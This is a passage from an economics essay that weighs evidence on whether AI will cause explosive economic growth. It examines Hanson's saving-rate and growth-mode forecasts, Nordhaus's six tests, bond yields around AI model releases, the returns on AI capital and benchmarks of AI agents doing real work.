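For 1995 this is 3.4% divided by 5%, or 68%. The saving trend is the history of growth in another form, so it isn't separate evidence that growth will speed up.

It is also a form that makes a very strong assumption look mild. When η is 1, the formula becomes

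s/i = 1 − (ρ − n)/(ρ + g_c)

As long as population growth stays below the discount rate, s/i reaches 100% only if consumption growth is infinite. If s/i follows a straight line to 100%, growth therefore rises slowly for a century and then goes to infinity. On Hanson's line, consumption growth passes 30% a year about 24 years before s/i reaches 100%, in the mid-2120s.

Since 1995, s/i has fallen below its trend line. Consumption per head still grows at roughly 2% a year, but population growth has slowed to about 0.9%. The formula therefore now gives 2.9% divided by 5%, or 58%, compared with 74% on the trend. If s/i rose from 58% at its old pace, it would reach 100% around 2235. The best straight line through all five points reaches 100% around 2210, and a line through the last two points never reaches it. If the population stopped growing, s/i would fall to 40%, even if technology kept improving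 at its current rate.

Hanson's assumed preferences matter even more than the new data. The table repeats the calculation with two other pairs of values from the research on savers. The last column shows 1/η, the level that s/i approaches as growth becomes very fast.

| Preferences | 1750 | 1995 | Now | Level at very fast growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = 3%, η = 1 (Hanson) | 13% | 68% | 58% | 100% |
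| ρ = 1%, η = 1.6 | 40% | 81% | 69% | 63% |
| ρ = 0.5%, η = 1.25 | 80% | 113% | 97% | 80% |

With either of the other pairs, the 1995 economy was already above the level that is supposed to mark the singularity, so there is no future date to calculate. The 2150 forecast therefore deserves very little weight.

### Forecasts from past growth modes

In the same year, Hanson got earlier dates with a different method. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) fitted a curve to 54 estimates of world output going back two million years. The curve consists of periods, or modes, in which output doubles at regular intervals. In his preferred version, the doubling time was 224,000 years for hunters, 909 years for farmers and 6.3 years for industry, though the world was still slowly approaching the industrial pace.

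Each mode was roughly 150 to 240 times as fast as the one before. If the next mode is faster by a similar factor, output will double every one to three weeks. To estimate when that mode would begin, Hanson assumed that industry would last for as many doublings as some earlier mode had. He got 1976, 1996, 2067, 2072, 2075 or 2120, depending on which earlier mode he used and how he counted.

Two of those dates had already passed, and Hanson's own check suggests that the rest aren't reliable. When he refitted the curve with data only up to 1900, he got almost the same doubling time for industry, 6.4 years, but the date when industry takes over from farming moved from 2020 to 2060. He concluded that the method estimates growth rates better than timing.

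In his paper on machine intelligence, Hanson cites a bolder result from the same research, a median prediction that the world economy would move to a doubling time of one to two years around 2025. That means growth of 41% to 100% a year. Growth was 3.5% in 2025, and the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) projects 3.1% for 2026 and 3.4% for 2027. At 3.1%, output takes 23 years to double, compared with the figure of about 15 years that Hanson gave for his own day, so the world has also moved away from the six-year pace.

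Hanson noted that 2025 was also about when cheap computers would match the power of a human brain. By the estimates Binder used, server hardware with that much power now costs about $9,000. The hardware arrived roughly on time but explosive growth did not follow, so such growth evidently requires more than hardware.

Hanson's 2004 forecast, which Finney quoted, could still come true. Hanson expected a new growth mode within about seven more doublings of world output, with a doubling time of 7 to 16 days. He took seven doublings to mean seventy years, which puts the deadline at about 2074. But at 3.1% growth, seven doublings take about 160 years. Since the theory is based on the number of doublings, slower growth moves the deadline to the 2160s, close to the date from the saving trend. Both deadlines are little more than guesses, because there have been only three earlier transitions to learn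 from.

### Nordhaus's six tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021, first circulated in 2015), the economist William Nordhaus asks what the years before a singularity would look like and searches ordinary economic statistics for signs that one is approaching.

Hanson's blog post *Failed Singularity Model* describes a typical simulation. The amount of labour is constant, technology makes capital 10% more effective every year, and the elasticity of substitution between labour and information capital is 1.25. Because the two substitute easily, firms use more capital as it improves, and its share of income rises. Growth therefore accelerates even though the pace of innovation is constant. The yearly improvement directly adds about 4 percentage points to growth when capital receives 40% of income, and about 9 points when it receives 90%.

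Nordhaus derived six predictions from this model. Four failed, in the sense that the data moved in the opposite direction.

| If a singularity were approaching | What Nordhaus found | Recent figures |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth would speed up | It was slowing | 0.8% in US business in 2025 |
| Wage growth would speed up | It was slowing | US labour's share is down to 57%, so pay has lagged behind output |
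| Capital would grow faster than output | It grew more slowly | Capital input grew 2.7% and output 2.6% in US business in 2025 |
| Capital goods would become cheap very quickly | Outside computing, prices fell slowly | Memory chips are becoming more expensive |
| Capital's share would head towards 100% | It was rising, but would take about a century | 43% in the US, up from 36 or 37% in the 1950s and 1960s |
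| Information capital would dominate the capital stock | Its share was rising, but would take more than a century | Capital spending by four technology companies may rise 80% in 2026 |

The recent figures, mostly from the Bureau of Labor Statistics and FRED, show little change. Capital's share has risen by about a tenth of a point a year since the 1950s and 1960s, and at that pace it would take more than five centuries to reach 100%. The AI boom has raised the price of memory chips, which the IMF mentions as a new source of inflation, and this is the opposite of the predicted direction. Only the last row shows a sharp change in the predicted direction.

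Productivity may not even be growing exponentially, let alone faster. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) compared two descriptions of total factor productivity across countries and periods. In one, each year's gain is proportional to the level already reached. In the other, the gains stay about the same size, so the growth rate falls. For example, if productivity starts at 100 and gains one point a year, its growth rate falls from 1% to 0.5% in a century. The data favoured constant gains, even when the statistical method started out heavily biased against them.

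A commentator quoted in the forum post *are we approaching the singularity* accepted Nordhaus's results as evidence against an early singularity. Based only on economic arguments like these, they would put the chance of a singularity by 2100 below 50%. However, they found some details of Nordhaus's model implausible, such as its very large share of information capital.

The tests are good at detecting a gradual approach, in which capital already replaces labour easily and only has to accumulate, but much worse at detecting a change in what machines can do. In Hanson's model of machine intelligence, growth stays at 4.3% until machine workers become cheap enough to hire, and then rises to 45%. Shortly before the change, an economist would have found that productivity growth, income shares and the ratio of capital to output were all steady. The tests are therefore strong evidence against the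 claim that a singularity is already under way, but only weak evidence against one that starts when machines learn to do most jobs.

### Interest rates as a forecast

Investors have to look further ahead than statisticians do. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that if investors expected AI to transform the economy, long-term real interest rates would already be high. By the Ramsey rule, people who expect to be much richer want to save less. People who expect to be dead also want to save less. If m is the yearly risk of extinction, then

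safe rate = ρ + m + ηg_c

and either kind of expectation raises it. Share prices are harder to read. Faster growth raises future profits but also raises the rate at which investors discount them, and a risk of extinction lowers the value of any share.

Several kinds of evidence link real interest rates to expected growth. In the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, high real yields on inflation-linked bonds have tended to precede decades of faster growth. Chow and colleagues also found the link when they compared changes in yields with changes in forecasters' growth expectations, when they used bursts of valuable patents as a source of good news about growth, and when they built real interest rates for 89 countries from surveys of expected inflation. But the bond data cover only two or three decades per country, and the ten- to twenty-year periods being compared overlap, so they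 contain few independent observations. Over a business cycle, the relation can reverse, because a central bank that raises rates slows the economy.

In *AGI and the EMH* (2023), the same three economists concluded from low 30- to 50-year real interest rates that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly mistaken.

A small calculation suggests this conclusion is too strong. Suppose consumption normally grows at 2% a year, η is 1 and ρ is 1%, so the thirty-year real yield is 3%. Now suppose investors see some chance that in fifteen years growth will jump to 30% a year and stay there.

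| Chance of explosive growth | Thirty-year real yield |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 20% | 3.7% |
| 50% | 5.2% |
| 80% | 8.0% |
| 100% | 15.1% |

A bond's yield rises little until explosive growth is more likely than not. The bond pays the same amount whatever happens, and if growth explodes, that money will be worth almost nothing to people seventy times richer. Its price today therefore depends almost entirely on the future in which growth stays ordinary. A 20% chance of explosive growth lowers the price by about 20%, which adds only 0.7 percentage points a year to the yield over thirty years. A 20% chance of extinction has the same effect. Low yields are therefore strong evidence that investors don't consider explosive growth nearly certain, but only weak evidence that they put its probability below 20%.

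*Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) gives another reason for caution, arguing that the effect of growth on saving depends on the kind of growth. If growth means more of the same goods, an extra dollar matters less in the future. But if it brings new goods, such as a drug that adds ten healthy years, people may want to save more so that they can afford them. Investors who expect extinction also have little to gain from betting on it, since they profit only if other investors come to agree while there is still time to spend the money.

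The most serious objection to Hanson's argument concerns the difference between safe and risky returns. *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) presents a model in which machines automate most labour and growth rises from 2% to 11% a year. The riskless rate falls to near zero, while the extra return that investors demand on shares rises from 6% to more than 20%. The return on risky capital therefore climbs above 20% even as government bond yields fall. This is consistent with Hanson's argument, because his r is the risky return.

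### Bond yields around AI releases

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi examined bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and were still lower six weeks later. They should have risen if good news about AI made investors expect faster growth.

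The fall in yields was concentrated around model releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner. Dropping any three releases or allowing for other economic news did not remove the pattern. Yields often began to fall before the release date, perhaps because some outsiders had early access to the models.

In a simple model with a risk aversion of two, the average release lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year. Alternatively, it lowered the yearly probability of an extreme outcome, either extinction or an end to scarcity, by 0.098 points. Neither is an obvious response to better AI. Andrews and Farboodi list several other explanations:

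- AI may shift wealth towards owners of shares, while the people who buy safe bonds expect to become poorer.
- The gains may go to rich households, who save more of their income and put part of it into bonds.
- Faster growth may improve the government's finances and make its debt safer.

On any of these accounts, yields could fall while investors expected the economy as a whole to grow faster.

The pattern also depends on which models are included. Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) reproduced the fall in yields for models that companies keep to themselves. Around the median release of an open-weight model, one that anyone can download, yields rose by roughly 0.1 points. With both kinds included, the cumulative effect was hard to distinguish from zero. Bond investors seem to pay attention to AI, but it is still unclear what they expect from it, and these studies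 can't be used to date a rise to a high return.

### Yields in 2026

Real yields have risen considerably since Chow and colleagues wrote. The thirty-year US real yield averaged 2.58% in December 2025 (St. Louis Fed, *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity*, 2026) and was about 2.95% on 24 September (Kotok, *The Scott Bessent Trade*, 2026). The ten-year real yield was 2.36% in mid-July, compared with a long-term average of 0.99% (YCharts, *10 Year Real Treasury Rate*, 2026), and had reached 2.91% by 2 December (EconoTimes, *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%*, 2026).

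Investors disagree about how much of this is due to AI. Strategists at ING bank attribute about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, mostly through expectations of growth, and the rest mainly to inflation and government deficits, according to The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026). Brooks's *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?* (2026) argues from data on American saving and investment that the budget deficit is overwhelmingly responsible. Inflation probably doesn't explain most of the rise, because the increase in ten-year yields since February has been mostly in real yields, according to Chinn's *Is It Real?* (2026).

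If the whole rise in the thirty-year real yield between December and September came from investors thinking explosive growth more likely, the calculation above implies that they raised the probability they assign to it by about 10 percentage points. If only a fifth of the rise did, the increase would be about 2 points.

The gap between short-term and long-term Treasury yields doesn't suggest that investors expect a boom within ten years. In early December, the two-year yield was 4.86% and the ten-year yield was 5.07%. If investors expected growth to take off soon, they would expect much higher rates later in the decade than now, and the gap would be far wider than 0.21 percentage points. At the end of March, in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations had not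 shown up in interest rates.

AI can also raise interest rates without anyone expecting explosive growth, because data centres compete with other investments for savings. Robertson (2026) reported in *Analysis-AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar companies had sold nearly $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, twice as much as in all of 2025, and that real borrowing costs in the major economies were at their highest in more than a decade. Hanson's essay describes the same mechanism, in which new projects raise the demand for capital and the return on everything else has to rise to match. So far that return has risen by less than one percentage point.

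### What AI capital earns

American business capital returned 10.7% before tax in 2024, near the top of its range since 1970. If AI has produced a very high return anywhere, it should be on the computers that run it.

Rental prices allow a rough estimate of the return. Binder's eight-chip server costs $425,000, including $150,000 for its share of a data centre building, and rents for about $140,000 a year. Suppose power and upkeep cost $20,000 a year, and after five years the server is worthless but the building keeps two thirds of its value. If rents hold steady, the owner earns about 17% a year, or about 6% if the server lasts only three years. If rents fall by 20% a year as newer chips come onto the market, the owner earns about 3.5%. If rents halve every two years, as Hanson assumed computer prices would, the owner loses money.

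The return on AI servers could be double that on ordinary capital or well below it, depending on how quickly today's chips become obsolete. Either way, it is far below the more than 2,000% a year that one of these servers would earn if it could replace 130 office workers at their current pay.

Total spending leaves the return just as uncertain. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on capital in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, and plan to spend up to $740 billion in 2026, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). If most of that $1.15 trillion is AI capital that loses a fifth of its value each year, it has to bring in about $320 billion a year after running costs to earn a net 8%, or nearly $500 billion if it loses 35% a year.

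According to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of about $100 billion in July 2026. The four companies also earn money by renting computers to other customers and by using AI in their own products, so the two totals aren't directly comparable. But current revenue probably doesn't justify current spending, and the investors are counting on growth, with some reason. *the tables have turned on ai sceptics* puts revenue growth in 2025 at 200 to 300% for OpenAI and around 800% for Anthropic, although growth at successful software companies usually drops by a third to a half each time revenue doubles. If the combined $100 billion only tripled in a year, it would be close to the lower of the two targets.

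Even if AI capital earned 100% a year, the return on general capital would still be low. Two years of spending by the four companies comes to about 1.3% of the American stock of fixed assets, so the average return would rise only from 8% to a little over 9%. The marginal return would rise even less, since someone building a warehouse or a bakery could still borrow at close to the old rate.

A high return on AI would spread to bakeries in one of two ways. AI could make the bakery itself more productive, for example by running it without staff. Or data centres could absorb so much of the world's saving that nobody would fund a bakery until bread became expensive enough to give a similar return. The second process has begun on a small scale. The spending planned for 2026 equals about 2.5% of American output, or roughly a seventh of the country's productive investment, though some of the money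 goes abroad. For the return on the worst investment that still gets funded to reach 30%, AI would have to absorb several times as much and still earn 30% on the last dollar invested, without running short of chips, power or customers.

### How much work machines can do

The return on general capital would rise most if machines could replace workers across the economy. Machines have come much closer to replacing workers in office work during the past year. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

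If the odds of success kept multiplying at the same rate, agents' success rate would pass 90% in the autumn of 2027. But this forecast rests on only two data points, and freelance projects are easier to hand over than most jobs because they come with a brief and a finished product. Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own research, and none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

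AI is further behind at physical work. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) reports that a humanoid robot running Google DeepMind's models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success, but the trial covered only one kind of task. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), Artificial Analysis had general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid, and the best model succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts at ten tasks.

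Automating cognitive work alone would raise the return much less than automating physical work too. In Jones and Tonetti's model, machines that did all cognitive work would raise output by 18 to 48%. If capital's share of income stayed the same, this would raise the return on existing capital only from about 8% to between 10% and 14%. A return of 60% requires robots that can also build, mine and repair. Even after such robots exist, industry will need several years to make enough of them.

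### What forecasters expect

Todd scored 18 months of predictions and found that nearly everyone had underestimated progress in AI itself. Superforecasters, who have exceptional records in forecasting contests, and the general public underestimated it the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and only the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd was more optimistic than most, but still expected AI to score 32% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September.

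Forecasts of economic growth have not failed in the same way. Chow and colleagues describe a 2023 survey of European economists in which 64% chose the answer that AI would raise world growth to between 4 and 6% over the following decade, though many added that they expected a smaller increase. The other 36% expected no change. Three years later growth is 3.1%, so the 36% have been closer so far, but most of the decade remains. In another survey they cite, the median AI researcher expected human-level machine intelligence before 2050, and the median economist expected it after 2070.

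Todd's result is a good reason to distrust the later of those two dates, but less of a reason to expect explosive growth soon, because world growth has stayed close to 3% during the 18 months in which AI has beaten nearly every forecast of its abilities. The IMF regards AI investment as a boost to demand for now, and says it is not yet clear whether higher productivity will follow.
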